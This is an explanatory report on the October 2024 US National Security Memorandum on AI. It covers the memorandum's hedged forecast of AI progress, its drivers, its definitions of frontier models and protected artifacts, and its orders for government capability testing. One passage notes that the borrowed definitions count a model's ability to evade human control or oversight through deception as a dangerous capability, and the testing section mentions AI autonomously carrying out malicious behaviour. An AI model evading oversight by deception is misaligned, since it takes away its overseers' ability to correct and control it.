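# Assumptions about frontier AI in the October 2024 US National Security Memorandum on AI

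## What was the October 2024 memorandum and why was it written?

National Security Memorandum 25 (NSM-25) was a directive on artificial intelligence that President Joe Biden signed on 24 October 2024. In it he ordered American defense, intelligence and other security agencies to help keep the country ahead in AI, to use AI in their own work, and to press for international rules on it. It was the first national security memorandum on AI, as McKenzie noted in *Biden Sets Priorities for Applications of AI to National Security* (2024). The White House published a companion document the same day, the "Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security" (the framework), with rules on how agencies may use AI. NSM-25 stayed in force for a little over nineteen months, until President Donald Trump replaced it.

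### What a national security memorandum is

A national security memorandum is an order from the president to the executive branch. It differs from the better-known executive order mostly in name. The Constitution does not expressly give presidents the power to issue directives, but according to the Congressional Research Service's *Presidential Directives* (2019), it has been generally accepted since George Washington's time that a president needs this power to manage the executive branch. Orders on national security became an important source of policy after the Second World War. National security directives include both discussion papers for senior advisers and decisions that set policy, and many stay classified for years or decades. The October 2024 memorandum, NSM-25, was a policy decision, and it was unusually long and public for one.

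Presidents often rename the series. George W. Bush signed National Security Presidential Directives, Barack Obama signed Presidential Policy Directives, and Trump signs National Security Presidential Memoranda. Biden began with "National Security Directive" and then settled on "National Security Memorandum". The Federation of American Scientists pointed out that George H. W. Bush had already used the first name.

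A presidential directive has the same legal effect whether or not it is called an executive order. In January 2000 the White House counsel asked about this at the Office of Legal Counsel, the part of the Justice Department that advises the executive branch on legal matters. Randolph Moss, then its acting head, answered in *Legal Effectiveness of a Presidential Directive, as Compared to an Executive Order* (2000) that legal effect depends on the substance of the president's decision rather than the form of the document. Moss also concluded that a directive remains in force after a change of administration until a president acts again, unless its text provides otherwise.

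NSM-25 remained in force after Biden left office, but his successor could end it with just a signature. Trump did so on 5 June 2026, as Government Executive reported in *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (2026). Subsection 3(f) of the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) "rescinds and replaces" NSM-25 and its associated guidance. Congress did not vote on either document, but it can withhold money, and Biden made every task in NSM-25 depend on "the availability of appropriations" (subsection 8(b)).

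The memorandum bound only the government. Biden (2024) addressed *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* to 26 officials, from the vice president and cabinet secretaries to the directors of intelligence agencies. Under subsection 8(c), nobody could enforce it in court. The public text contained no orders to AI companies. Safety testing of their models was "voluntary" (3.3(c)), and one of the main testing tasks was "subject to private sector cooperation" (3.3(e)(i)). The memorandum could still affect companies indirectly, through government contracts or reviews of foreign investment.

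### Why Biden commissioned it

Biden had ordered the memorandum a year earlier in the White House's *Executive Order 14110* (2023), which he signed on 30 October 2023. The order covered many aspects of AI, including biosecurity, visas and the labor market, but deliberately left a gap around national security systems, which are government information systems used for intelligence, military or similarly sensitive work. Its guidelines for testing AI, for example, did not cover AI inside those systems (4.1(a)(ii)). To fill the gap, Section 4.8 gave the national security adviser and the deputy chief of staff for policy 270 days to run a process across the agencies and submit a proposed memorandum to the president.

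That put the deadline for the proposal at 26 July 2024. Biden signed the finished memorandum 90 days later.

Section 4.8 required the memorandum to guide the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies in adopting AI, with safeguards wherever it might affect people's rights or safety. The memorandum also had to direct action against the use of AI by adversaries and other foreign actors.

The resulting memorandum was much broader. It covered government use and foreign threats, but it also dealt with the health of the American AI industry: immigration for AI researchers, permits for data centers and power lines, protection of companies' secrets from foreign spies, and government testing of commercial models. In *The Biden Administration's National Security Memorandum on AI Explained*, analysts at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, noted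 that the memorandum was narrower in the kinds of AI it addressed. The executive order had dealt with AI of all kinds, while the memorandum gave little attention to the face recognition, voice recognition and similar tools of 2012 to 2022 and concentrated on the newest general-purpose models.

The memorandum was written partly because private companies owned the technology. In the speech announcing the memorandum, the national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, said that the government had played an early and critical role in nuclear physics, space exploration and the internet, but that private companies had driven most of the past decade's progress in AI. A strategy that covered only the government's own systems would have missed most of the important AI development.

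Officials also told CSIS that they had taken inspiration from early Cold War strategy papers such as NSC-68, the 1950 document that recommended a massive arms buildup in response to the Soviet nuclear program. CSIS called the analogy imperfect because NSM-25 did not call for such a buildup. It also suggested a more practical motive, which was to give allies a fuller justification for the October 2022 restrictions on exports of advanced AI chips to China. The administration had publicly justified the restrictions by pointing to China's military, but some allies thought this was not enough reason to reverse 25 years of trade policy. NSM-25 explained that Washington considered leadership in the most advanced AI strategically critical in itself.

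### What the document contained

NSM-25 is nearly 40 pages long and has eight sections. Section 1 explains the policy and the reasoning behind it, including a short passage on where AI was heading. Section 2 lists three objectives: to lead the world's development of safe AI, to "harness powerful AI" for national security, and to build a stable international framework for governing AI. Sections 3, 4 and 5 give named agencies tasks for each objective. Section 6 covers coordination and reporting, section 7 defines terms, and section 8 contains the usual legal provisions.

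Many of the tasks had deadlines, which ran from 30 to 540 days after signing. A sample, with the dates worked out:

| Deadline | Task | Subsection |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days (23 November 2024) | The Defense Department and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence form a working group on buying AI | 4.1(e)(i) |
| 45 days (8 December 2024) | The chief AI officers of eleven agencies form a coordination group | 6(b)(ii) |
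| 90 days (22 January 2025) | The national security adviser convenes agencies to look at faster visa processing | 3.1(c)(iv) |
| 180 days (22 April 2025) | The AI Safety Institute pursues tests of at least two frontier models before their release | 3.3(e)(i) |
| 270 days (21 July 2025) | Seven departments and other bodies send the president their first progress reports | 6(b)(i) |
| 540 days (17 April 2026) | White House offices develop guidance on computer-based biological and chemical research | 3.3(g)(v) |

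Biden signed the memorandum twelve days before a presidential election. Only the 30-day and 45-day tasks fell due before his term ended on 20 January 2025, and the 90-day tasks were due two days after it ended. McKenzie observed at the time that the timetable left much of the work to the discretion of his successor. The memorandum nevertheless called for annual progress reports for at least five years.

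The memorandum has two companion texts. One is the framework, which subsection 4.2(e) required. It bans some uses of AI and allows "high-impact" uses only with minimum safeguards. Biden described it as the national security counterpart to the rules that the White House budget office had issued for other federal agencies in March 2024. The National Security Council's Deputies Committee, a group of senior officials just below cabinet level, had to approve and periodically review the framework, so officials could revise the rules without asking the president to sign a new memorandum. CSIS cites this easier revision process as one reason for keeping the documents separate. The framework also applies to AI in general, while the memorandum concentrates on the most advanced models.

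The other companion is a classified annex. Biden disclosed it in subsection 1(a) and gave one example of its contents, "countering adversary use of AI". The annex contains orders as well as analysis, since subsection 6(b)(i) requires agencies to report on the tasks it gives them. Because it is classified, any study of the memorandum's assumptions is limited. Countering adversaries was half of what section 4.8 had asked for, and the government's most candid estimates of what AI would soon be able to do are quite possibly in the annex.

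### AI in the autumn of 2024

Most of the vocabulary in NSM-25 comes from the AI industry and is easiest to explain alongside what the industry was selling at the time.

*Large language models* were attracting the most attention at the time. These programs learn from enormous quantities of text to predict what comes next, which enables them to answer questions, write computer code and summarize documents. OpenAI's ChatGPT had made them famous in late 2022, and by 2024 many could also handle images. The memorandum also explicitly includes "a broader class of increasingly general-purpose and computationally intensive systems" (1(d)).

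On 12 September 2024, six weeks before the signing, OpenAI (2024) released o1-preview, the first of a series of models trained to work through a problem at length before answering. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI models, reports on its page *o1-preview* that the model scored 31% on mock problems in the style of an American high-school mathematics competition, compared with 6% for OpenAI's earlier GPT-4o. OpenAI reported a larger gain for a successor it was still developing, which scored 83% on a qualifying exam for the International Mathematical Olympiad, compared with 13% for GPT-4o. Readers often wrongly attribute the 83% to o1-preview.

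On 22 October, two days before the signing, Anthropic released an upgraded version of its model Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Developers could now have it operate a computer roughly as a person does, by looking at the screen, moving the cursor, clicking and typing. Anthropic's *Introducing computer use, a new Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and Claude 3.5 Haiku* (2024) called the feature experimental and "at times cumbersome and error-prone". On OSWorld, a test of everyday computer tasks, the model succeeded 14.9% of the time working from screenshots alone, compared with 7.8% for the next-best system, and 22.0% of the time when allowed more steps. It was much stronger at programming, solving 49.0% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real software faults, up from 33.4% for the previous version.

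In October 2024, *frontier AI* meant the most capable general-purpose systems of the time. The memorandum defines a frontier model as one "near the cutting-edge of performance" on public benchmarks or similar assessments (7(a)(v)). The definition is relative, so the models it covers change as the field advances. On Epoch AI's index of overall capability, o1-preview ranked 2nd of 71 models at its release, but by 2026 it was tied for 151st of 247. The memorandum's order to test frontier models therefore applied to different, more capable models a year later, without any amendment.

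Biden's executive order instead set a threshold in *compute*, the processing power used to train and run models. Until the Commerce Department chose its own criteria, companies had to report on any model that took more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations (a hundred trillion trillion calculations) to train. A fixed threshold is easy to check but becomes outdated. NSM-25 has no such threshold, although compute matters a great deal in it. It states that AI development "depends heavily on computational resources" (3.1(d)), and several of its tasks concern chips, data centers and electricity.

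Training produces *model weights*, the learned numbers that determine how a model responds. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model without paying to train it, which makes them an obvious target for spies. The memorandum classes them as "critical technical artifacts" (CTAs) that need protection, with the caveat that "[f]uture paradigms may rely on different CTAs" (7(a)(iv)).

A *capability evaluation* tests what a model can do, including things its developer would rather it could not, such as helping to plan a cyberattack. It is often done before the public gets access. The US AI Safety Institute, part of the Commerce Department, and Britain's AI Security Institute (then the AI Safety Institute) had already evaluated the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet together, according to NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic's Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet*. OpenAI had also given both institutes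 early access to a research version of o1-preview. NSM-25 gave presidential backing to testing that was already under way.

Two other terms often come up in arguments about the memorandum, though neither appears in its public text. *Artificial general intelligence* (AGI) means AI that matches or exceeds people at almost all cognitive tasks. *Transformative AI* means AI that would change the economy or the balance of power on the scale of the industrial revolution. AGI is defined by what a system can do and transformative AI by its effect on the world, so either could in principle arrive without the other. A model that failed four-fifths of simple computer tasks was plainly neither, but Anthropic, for one, expected the failures to shrink quickly.

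### Why the forecast matters

A directive like this has to make assumptions about the future of AI. Biden told the Defense Department, the Energy Department and the intelligence agencies to consider large-scale AI whenever they planned new computing facilities, and where appropriate to build ones "capable of harnessing frontier AI" (3.1(e)(i)). Such facilities take years to finish, so the officials who approve them have to guess what kind of model they will run when they open. If progress stalls, an agency will have bought expensive capacity it does not need, and if progress speeds up, the facility may be too small before it opens. Procurement and testing also depend on guesses about future models. Procurement rules written for chatbots may not suit software that acts on its own, and an institute that prepares tests for the wrong dangers will report that a model is safe without having checked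 for the right ones. Subsection 1(e) states some of the memorandum's assumptions, and the rest are implicit in its instructions to the agencies.

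## What did the memorandum say about the pace and direction of AI progress?

The four sentences of subsection 1(e) contain almost everything in the public text about where AI was heading. The surrounding paragraphs, 1(c) to 1(h), mostly explain why AI matters to security agencies and how those agencies should change. Biden's predictions about the technology were cautious throughout, much more so than his instructions to the government.

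### The forecast in subsection 1(e)

The subsection's opening sentence says that predicting technological change "with certainty is impossible", but that "the foundational drivers that have underpinned recent AI progress show little sign of abating". The disclaimer is a very small concession, since few forecasters claim certainty.

That clause commits the government to a view of the inputs to AI, such as money and chips, but not of what future models will be able to do. It also describes conditions in October 2024, so it would have remained accurate even if investment had collapsed a year later. If anything, the wording was conservative. According to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, growth in the best scores on the group's capability index had accelerated by 90% in April 2024, six months before the signing.

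The memorandum's forecast, in the third sentence, is that AI under the current paradigm "may continue to become more powerful and general-purpose". "Continue" implies that past progress is a trend, but "may" means only that the trend could go on. The forecast is compatible with all four scenarios for 2030 in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), in which progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates.

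There was a technical reason to be surer about the inputs than about the results. More compute and data tend to improve models overall, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that researchers cannot reliably predict when a specific ability will appear. For example, models became sharply better at adding large numbers once people prompted them to work step by step.

American intelligence agencies have a standard vocabulary for degrees of confidence, which helps to show how weak "may" is. ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), issued by the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, assigns a range of probabilities to each approved term. An older, declassified survey by Wark, in *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, asked 240 intelligence analysts what odds they attached to such words. NSM-25 contains several of them:

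| Word | Claim in the memorandum | ODNI's range | Most common answer in Wark's survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| "almost certainly" | Foreign states aim to obtain the fruits of American AI (3.2(a)) | 95–99% | 90% |
| "likely" | AI will affect almost all areas of national security (1(g)) | 55–80% | 70% |
| "may" | AI will continue to become more powerful and general-purpose (1(e)) | Not on the scale | 50% |
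| "could" | Current and near-future AI will pose significant risks (3.3(a)) | Not on the scale | 50%, with no consensus |

The scale governs intelligence reports, not presidential orders, and there is no reason to think that "may" in the memorandum means even odds. The ranking is still informative, because the memorandum uses much stronger language about foreign spies than about the progress of AI. ODNI also expects analysts to address the likelihood, timing and nature of a development. Subsection 1(e) gives no timing and describes the nature of future AI with only two adjectives.

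The memorandum's fourth sentence states without hedging that developing and using these systems "requires an evolving array of resources, infrastructure, competencies, and workflows", many of them different from what earlier technologies needed. This claim supports the orders in the rest of the document. An agency that accepts it has to start hiring and building now, even if it doesn't know how good the models of 2027 will be.

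Some outside commentators interpreted the passage as a stronger claim than its wording supports. In *Noteworthy* (2024), a line-by-line commentary from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, Paul Scharre called section 1(e) an important acknowledgment of the trend toward larger, more general models. Caleb Withers expected that by 2030 frontier models would be trained with at least 10,000 times the compute of GPT-4, and he thought it would be reckless not to prepare for dramatic advances. The memorandum supports the advice to prepare but contains no estimate of future compute.

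### The four drivers

Subsection 1(e) lists four factors behind recent progress, and each raises capability in a different way.

*Algorithmic improvements* are better methods of designing and training models. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), published seven months before the memorandum, describes them as reducing the data or computation needed to reach a fixed level of performance. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) cites an estimate that this reduction is about threefold a year. At that rate, a model that takes 900 units of compute to train this year would take 300 next year and 100 the year after. Biden's word "compounding" fits this pattern, since each gain multiplies the ones before it. The gains also arrive quickly, because a company can use a better training method in its next model.

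*More efficient hardware* performs more calculations per dollar, so a developer with a fixed budget can train a larger model or train the same model on more data.

*Industry investment* pays for chips, researchers and experiments. The memorandum describes "a growing willingness in industry to invest substantially in research and development". Unlike an existing chip design, that willingness can disappear quickly. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that companies may cut spending sharply if their investments fail to produce revenue, which would slow the growth of compute.

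*Larger training data sets* give a model more examples to learn from, so it picks up more subjects and rarer patterns. A bigger model trained on too little data wastes much of its capacity. Data quality also matters, and developers now add artificially generated data to what they collect from people.

Compute is not on the list, although it is usually the first thing that AI researchers mention. It is there indirectly, because investment and hardware efficiency together determine how much compute a developer can buy:

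*compute = money spent × calculations per dollar*

Algorithmic efficiency then multiplies the result, so modest improvements in several drivers at once can produce a large jump. If a company triples its spending while chips deliver a third more calculations per dollar, its compute grows fourfold. If its algorithms also become three times as efficient, the next model gets the equivalent of twelve times the original compute.

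Biden's four drivers partly depend on one another. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) examined efficiency gains between 2017 and 2023 and found that most of them depended on scale. Two changes accounted for 88% of the estimated gains, measured logarithmically: the switch from an older network design, the LSTM, to the transformer, which underlies today's language models, and a better balance between model size and training data. Both improve efficiency more at larger amounts of compute. If that is right, a halt in the growth of compute would also slow algorithmic progress, and two or three of the drivers could abate together.

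The list also leaves out inference (running a trained model), which was just becoming an important driver of progress. OpenAI's o1-preview improved its answers by using more compute on each question after training was over. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* treats this as a source of capability on top of the traditional inputs. Section 3.1(e)(iii) of the memorandum orders an Energy Department pilot project that covers "training, fine-tuning, and inference", but the memorandum does not name inference as a reason to expect progress. It also does not name the use of AI to speed up AI research, which *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* identifies as a possible cause of much faster algorithmic gains. The word "include" in 1(e) leaves room for other factors.

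### The paradigm shift

In subsection 1(c), Biden called AI "an era-defining technology" with "significant and growing relevance to national security". In subsection 1(d), he described "a paradigm shift within the AI field" that had occurred mostly outside government.

A paradigm here means the dominant way of building AI. Under the older paradigm, developers trained a separate model for each job, such as recognizing faces or transcribing speech. Under the newer one, a company trains a single very large model on broad data, and its customers apply it to many jobs. CSIS pointed out that both paradigms rely on deep learning, the technique of training many-layered networks on data, so the models' breadth changed more than the underlying method.

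In *The National Security Memorandum on Artificial Intelligence*, a set of reactions from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Jacob Feldgoise took the memorandum's frontier models to be transformers and noted that they need orders of magnitude more compute than earlier types. The memorandum never mentions the transformer. It describes the new era in terms of "unprecedented aggregations of specialized computational power" and scientific expertise, much of which was in private companies. This was probably the wiser choice for a document meant to last for years, because a company could replace the transformer without ending the paradigm that Biden described.

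Biden stated the shift to the current AI paradigm as a fact but left its consequences open. He wrote that the government "must urgently consider" how the paradigm "could transform the national security mission" (1(d)). Subsection 1(g) partly answers this with the memorandum's most concrete prediction about the direction of AI, that many functions agencies had served with "individual bespoke tools" may work better on systems that depend, "at least in part", on "a shared, multi-purpose AI capability".

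An intelligence agency might, for example, have one program to translate intercepted messages, another to find vehicles in satellite photographs and a third to sort reports by topic, each with its own supplier, training data and security approval. Under 1(g), the agency might replace all three with services built on one general model, which it could share with other agencies. When the supplier improved that model, all three services could improve at once.

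The prediction contains several hedges ("many", "may", "at least in part"), but later provisions rely on it. Subsection 4.1(j) refers to "the generality and economies of scale offered by frontier AI models", and 4.1(k)(i)(B) calls for guidance on consolidated research, development and procurement of general-purpose systems.

Sam Bresnick's comments for CSET suggest a limit to this vision. Bresnick saw clear potential for frontier models in military decision-making and logistics, but noted that these uses were still largely unproven. The memorandum did not discuss the many uses for smaller models running on drones and other equipment. A drone with little power and an unreliable radio link cannot depend on a huge model in a distant data center, so some bespoke tools would probably remain necessary however much general ones improved. Vivek Chilukuri of CNAS agreed with the aim of integration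 but expected agencies to resist it. Chilukuri also warned that common standards could lock the government into particular models and developers, which would be a problem because the best model changes every few months.

### How fast, and at what cost in compute

The memorandum's plainest statement about speed, in section 1(h), is that the "AI frontier is moving quickly". It also cites "the rapid rate of ongoing technological change" in section 4.2(a) as a reason to write rules that can adapt, and "the speed with which AI technology evolves" in section 6(a) as a reason for the government to learn quickly and adopt new capabilities. None of the three passages quantifies the speed.

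Subsection 1(f) addresses the government's own pace, saying that without "responsible speed" the United States risks "losing ground to strategic competitors". Scharre illustrated the problem for CNAS with rough figures. If the best American laboratories are 18 to 24 months ahead of Chinese ones, but the Pentagon is 5 to 10 years behind the private sector in adopting AI, the American lead is of little use. On this view, the most important number for national security is the delay between a model's release and its use by the government, and faster progress in AI makes any given delay more harmful.

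The memorandum is firmest about compute. Subsection 3.1(d) describes the current paradigm as heavily dependent on it, and concludes that to keep its lead the United States "must continue developing the world's most sophisticated AI semiconductors" and build the most advanced computing infrastructure. The policy has no conditions attached, even though its premise applies only to the "current paradigm". If a new method needed far less compute, the original argument for building the infrastructure would no longer hold, but the government would already have built it.

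Even within the current paradigm, better algorithms let the leader do more with its chips, but they also let everyone else reach last year's level with fewer. Compute therefore helps a country stay ahead more than it prevents others from reaching the same level later. The memorandum does not discuss this tension directly, though its provisions against theft address another way rivals can catch up with fewer resources.

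### Two definitions that leave room for change

The definition of a frontier AI model in section 7 has two requirements. The system must be "general-purpose", which excludes even impressive specialized systems, such as one that only predicts the shapes of proteins. It must also be near the cutting edge on "widely accepted publicly available benchmarks, or similar assessments of reasoning, science, and overall capabilities" (7(a)(v)), so it is judged against other systems of its time.

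The model o1-preview was near the cutting edge when Biden signed the memorandum, but a new general-purpose model with the same abilities would have fallen outside the memorandum's definition of a frontier model if released in early 2026. By then, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, several developers had adopted o1-preview's approach of spending more compute on each answer, and leading systems performed at gold-medal level in mathematics competitions. The government would therefore have had no reason under its frontier-testing orders to ask for early access to the new model.

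The score a model needs to count as frontier can rise a lot in a single year. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) cites one-year gains, reported by Stanford's AI Index in 2025, of 48.9 percentage points on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, and 67.3 points on the programming test SWE-bench. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) notes that most benchmarks saturate within years or even months of their introduction. Once most new models score close to 100%, a benchmark can no longer show which of them are near the cutting edge. The phrase "similar assessments" lets officials move to harder tests, but the definition doesn't specify who decides when to switch or how close to the cutting edge a model must be to count as "near" it.

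A relative definition also leaves out older models that are still dangerous. A model that could help someone make a weapon in 2024 can still do so in 2026, even though it is no longer near the frontier. The memorandum partly fills this gap by borrowing a term from Biden's 2023 executive order, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2023). A "dual-use foundation model" is a broadly applicable model with at least tens of billions of parameters that performs well at seriously dangerous tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. A model stays in this category as the field advances. The memorandum uses "frontier" for testing before release, and "dual-use" for the guidance to developers and for warnings about models that could seriously harm the public. The size requirement could become outdated, because developers keep making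 smaller models more capable.

The definition of critical technical artifacts (CTAs) also allows for technological change. A CTA is information that, in someone else's hands, "would substantially lower the costs of recreating, attaining, or using the model's capabilities" (7(a)(iv)). Because this test is based on the effort saved, it can still apply if the technology changes. Model weights are the main example under "the technical paradigm dominant in the AI industry today", and training data and code qualify in some cases. The definition ends with a remark that future paradigms may rely on different CTAs, which is the memorandum's most direct acknowledgment that another approach could displace the current one.

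Janet Egan of CNAS welcomed the move beyond weights and read the term as covering algorithms too. The text is less clear, since 3.2(d)(i) lists "algorithmic improvements" separately from CTAs. Distillation, in which a developer trains one model on the outputs of a stronger one, is a harder case. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, some researchers have transferred advanced abilities with as few as 1,000 examples. Any customer might be able to collect a file of 1,000 answers. Such a file contains no model weights, but it arguably meets the definition if it substantially lowers the cost of recreating the model's abilities.

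### What the text leaves out

The official public text describes models becoming "more powerful" and "more general-purpose", but it does not describe an endpoint for AI progress. The terms "artificial general intelligence", "AGI", "superintelligence", "transformative AI" and "human-level" do not appear in it.

The memorandum does not predict when AI will reach any particular capability, and the 
periods of days it specifies are all deadlines for officials. The closest thing to a forecast horizon is the phrase "near-future AI systems", which appears in 3.3(a), (e) and (f) without a definition. The word "soon" occurs once, in 3.1(a), and refers to how much money competitors may spend. The memorandum also gives no percentages or odds, so its hedged wording is the only guide to how confident the drafters were.

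The memorandum sets no capability threshold, meaning a test score or a particular ability that would oblige the government to act. Subsection 3.3(e)(iv) comes closest. If an agency determines that a dual-use model's capabilities "could be used to harm public safety significantly", the AI Safety Institute becomes the government's main channel for telling the developer and recommending ways to reduce the risk. This determination depends on an official's judgment rather than a measurement, and it leads only to discussion with the developer. The memorandum does not adopt the executive order's compute threshold, which is in section 4 of the order, because section 7 of the memorandum adopts only the definitions in section 3 of the order.

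Those borrowed definitions add one idea that the memorandum's own account of AI progress lacks. The Federal Register text includes "permitting the evasion of human control or oversight through means of deception or obfuscation" among the dangerous abilities that can make a model "dual-use". The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), another part of the Commerce Department, called this an "as-yet speculative risk" in a report on such models.

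## What capabilities did its orders to agencies prepare for?

Biden's orders on testing were much more specific than his forecast in 1(e). Subsection 3.3 names dangerous abilities that agencies had to test for. Because tests take money and scarce expertise, the list is a fair guide to which abilities officials thought close enough to worry about, though they could order a test for a danger without predicting that it would appear.

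### The abilities on the list

In section 3.3(e)(i), Biden told the AI Safety Institute (AISI) to assess whether frontier models could help with offensive cyber operations, speed up the development of biological or chemical weapons, "autonomously carry out malicious behavior", or "automate development and deployment of other models with such capabilities". AISI could add other risks.

Models of late 2024 could already do a little of this. AISI and Britain's AI Security Institute tested o1, the full version of o1-preview, before OpenAI released it on 5 December 2024. According to NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*, o1 solved 45% of AISI's 40 hacking challenges, compared with 35% for the best earlier model. On a different set of challenges, Britain's AI Security Institute found that o1 solved 36% of apprentice-level tasks, compared with 46% for the best earlier model. In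 biology, NIST reported that the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet mostly scored well below human experts on multiple-choice research questions, but sometimes beat them when it had access to bioinformatics software. Breaking into a defended network or making a weapon is much harder than solving practice problems, but the first two items on the list needed only more of the progress that testers could already measure.

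The item on autonomous malicious behavior is harder to interpret. It could mean a criminal telling an AI agent to run a fraud without further help or a model doing harm that nobody asked for, and the memorandum does not distinguish between them. AISI's draft guidance for developers, which 3.3(e)(ii) required, covers only deliberate misuse, not accidents.

The last item concerns the use of AI to automate the development of other models. AISI's test for this asks a model to improve the speed or quality of a smaller machine-learning system. A score of 0% means no improvement, and 100% matches the best human result. The upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged 57% and o1 averaged 48%, so models could already do a fair amount of routine AI engineering. The memorandum's order is narrower than the test because it covers only the development of models with dangerous abilities. This limit is slightly odd,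 since a model that can build a dangerous system can presumably build an ordinary one too. The memorandum treats automated research only as a threat to check for, not as a reason to expect faster progress.

Subsection 3.3(e)(iii) gave AISI 180 days to develop or recommend benchmarks for science, mathematics, code generation, general reasoning and any other general abilities likely to affect national security. These abilities aren't dangerous in themselves, but a model that gets better at code and reasoning will probably get better at hacking too, so general scores can give early warning of dangers that nobody has written a test for. New benchmarks would also help officials apply the memorandum's relative definition of a frontier model.

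In the CNAS commentary, Caleb Withers pointed to an ability outside the four named subjects: staying on track during long pieces of work. The models of 2024 were worse at this than people, and tended to drift off the task or repeat themselves. Withers thought that progress on this weakness could transform autonomous hacking and weapons research. AISI could measure this ability under "other categories", but the order did not require it.

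The guidance for developers had to explain how to measure dangerous abilities and how to check that safeguards work. *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, a January 2025 draft from the U.S. AI Safety Institute, advises companies to forecast a planned model's dangerous abilities before training it, using evidence from similar models already in use. It warns that the amount of data or compute is an imprecise guide to a model's abilities, and recommends more frequent testing where a forecast is uncertain. The memorandum includes a similar caution in section 1(e).

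Subsection 3.3(i) of the memorandum describes one capability as already demonstrated, the ability of AI systems to "extract previously inaccessible insight from redacted and anonymized data". It therefore orders the Defense Department, the Energy Department and the intelligence agencies to consider AI when they decide what to declassify and how to anonymize it. Officials cannot take back a released document, so they had to account for future models as well as current ones.

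### Who tests what

Biden divided the testing by subject and by whether it was classified. The AI Safety Institute (AISI) led the unclassified testing, and agencies with secret knowledge of weapons and hacking handled the classified testing. Companies took part in both voluntarily.

| Subject | Lead body | Type of test | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber, biological and chemical weapons, autonomy | AISI | Unclassified | Pursue tests of two models within 180 days (22 April 2025) |
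| Offensive cyber operations | National Security Agency (NSA), through its AI Security Center | Classified | Develop the capability within 120 days (21 February 2025) |
| Nuclear and radiological risks | Energy Department, mainly through the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) | Classified and unclassified | Seek to develop the capability within 120 days; first evaluation within 180 days |
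| Biological and chemical threats | Energy Department, Homeland Security and AISI | Classified | Roadmap within 210 days (22 May 2025); pilot project within 270 days (21 July 2025) |

The classified tests were necessary because an unclassified laboratory cannot check a model's answers against nuclear secrets. Withers added that high-quality specialist data can make a frontier model much more capable, and that governments hold much of the data relevant to weapons. A classified test can therefore come closer to what a foreign government might get out of a model. Because a spy agency that stole a model's weights would probably modify them, the NNSA had to test models both largely unmodified and, where appropriate, after fine-tuning (extra training on a particular subject) or other changes that could improve their performance.

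The nuclear order also called for automated tests with regular updates, an interface for human experts to probe models, and legal and technical arrangements for moving companies' models into secure facilities quickly. Most of this is worth the effort for an agency that expects a stream of new models, but not for a single evaluation.

The biological and chemical tests were on a slower schedule. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Summary of Biosecurity Provisions in the October 2024 National Security Memorandum* (2024) lists the steps, starting with a roadmap, followed by an Energy Department pilot to provide expertise and facilities. The need for a pilot suggests that suitable facilities did not yet exist. The roadmap had to include safeguards so that nobody would mistake the tests for weapons development, which is a danger when government scientists ask an AI model how to make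 a pathogen more harmful. Agencies also had 240 days to start supporting defensive uses of AI, such as software that screens custom DNA orders for dangerous sequences.

Under section 3.3(d), each agency had to judge for itself whether a model was reliable enough for government work. AISI's safety tests did not cover this, so a model could pass all of them and still be too unreliable for an intelligence analyst to use.

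In the White House's *Background Press Call on the U.S. Approach* (2024), officials described the memorandum as a "formal charter" for AISI. Colin Shea-Blymyer of CSET counted eight tasks for AISI with deadlines in the following year, and observed that it lacked significant funding and staff. Shea-Blymyer also found the division of roles between AISI and the expert agencies unclear. Within four weeks of the signing, AISI began to address this by forming a joint testing group with the Defense, Energy and Homeland Security departments and the National Institutes of Health, which it announced in NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*.

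### One model's path through the tests

Suppose that a company finishes training a frontier model in the spring of 2025, plans to release it on 30 June and agrees to every test. If all the agencies keep to the memorandum's deadlines, the sequence might be as follows:

1. **1 May:** The company gives AISI early access. AISI tests the model for hacking, biological and chemical weapons, autonomous behavior and AI development. Specialists from other agencies may help, as NSA staff did with the cyber tests of o1.
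2. **12 May:** The NNSA receives a copy at an appropriate level of classification, and its 30-day limit starts. The NSA begins its own classified cyber tests, which have to be "rapid" but have no fixed limit.
3. **11 June:** The NNSA has to complete its initial nuclear and radiological evaluation.
4. **By 30 June:** AISI tells the company and the national security adviser what risks it has found and suggests ways to reduce them. The company releases the model.
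5. **11 July:** The Energy Department reaches the last day for sharing its nuclear results with AISI, because a separate rule gives agencies 30 days after they complete an evaluation (3.3(f)(i)).
6. **21 July:** AISI and the Energy Department each send the president a first annual report, through the national security adviser. AISI summarizes its findings and whether any fixes worked. The Energy Department summarizes each nuclear evaluation and recommends whether to take corrective action. Both also have to assess whether their testing methods are good enough.

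In this example the public could have the model for eleven days before AISI learned the nuclear results. The agencies could share them sooner, of course, but the deadlines did not force them to, and the memorandum gave no one the power to make the company wait. Delays in moving the model to the NNSA would not count either, since the 30 days begin only once the agency has a usable copy. (The order refers to "a frontier AI model", so it may have required only one such evaluation. The example assumes that the limit applied to every model.)

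The 30-day limit is the best evidence in the testing orders that the drafters took fast progress into account. Companies were releasing important models every few months, so they would often have replaced a model before a six-month nuclear evaluation of it was finished.

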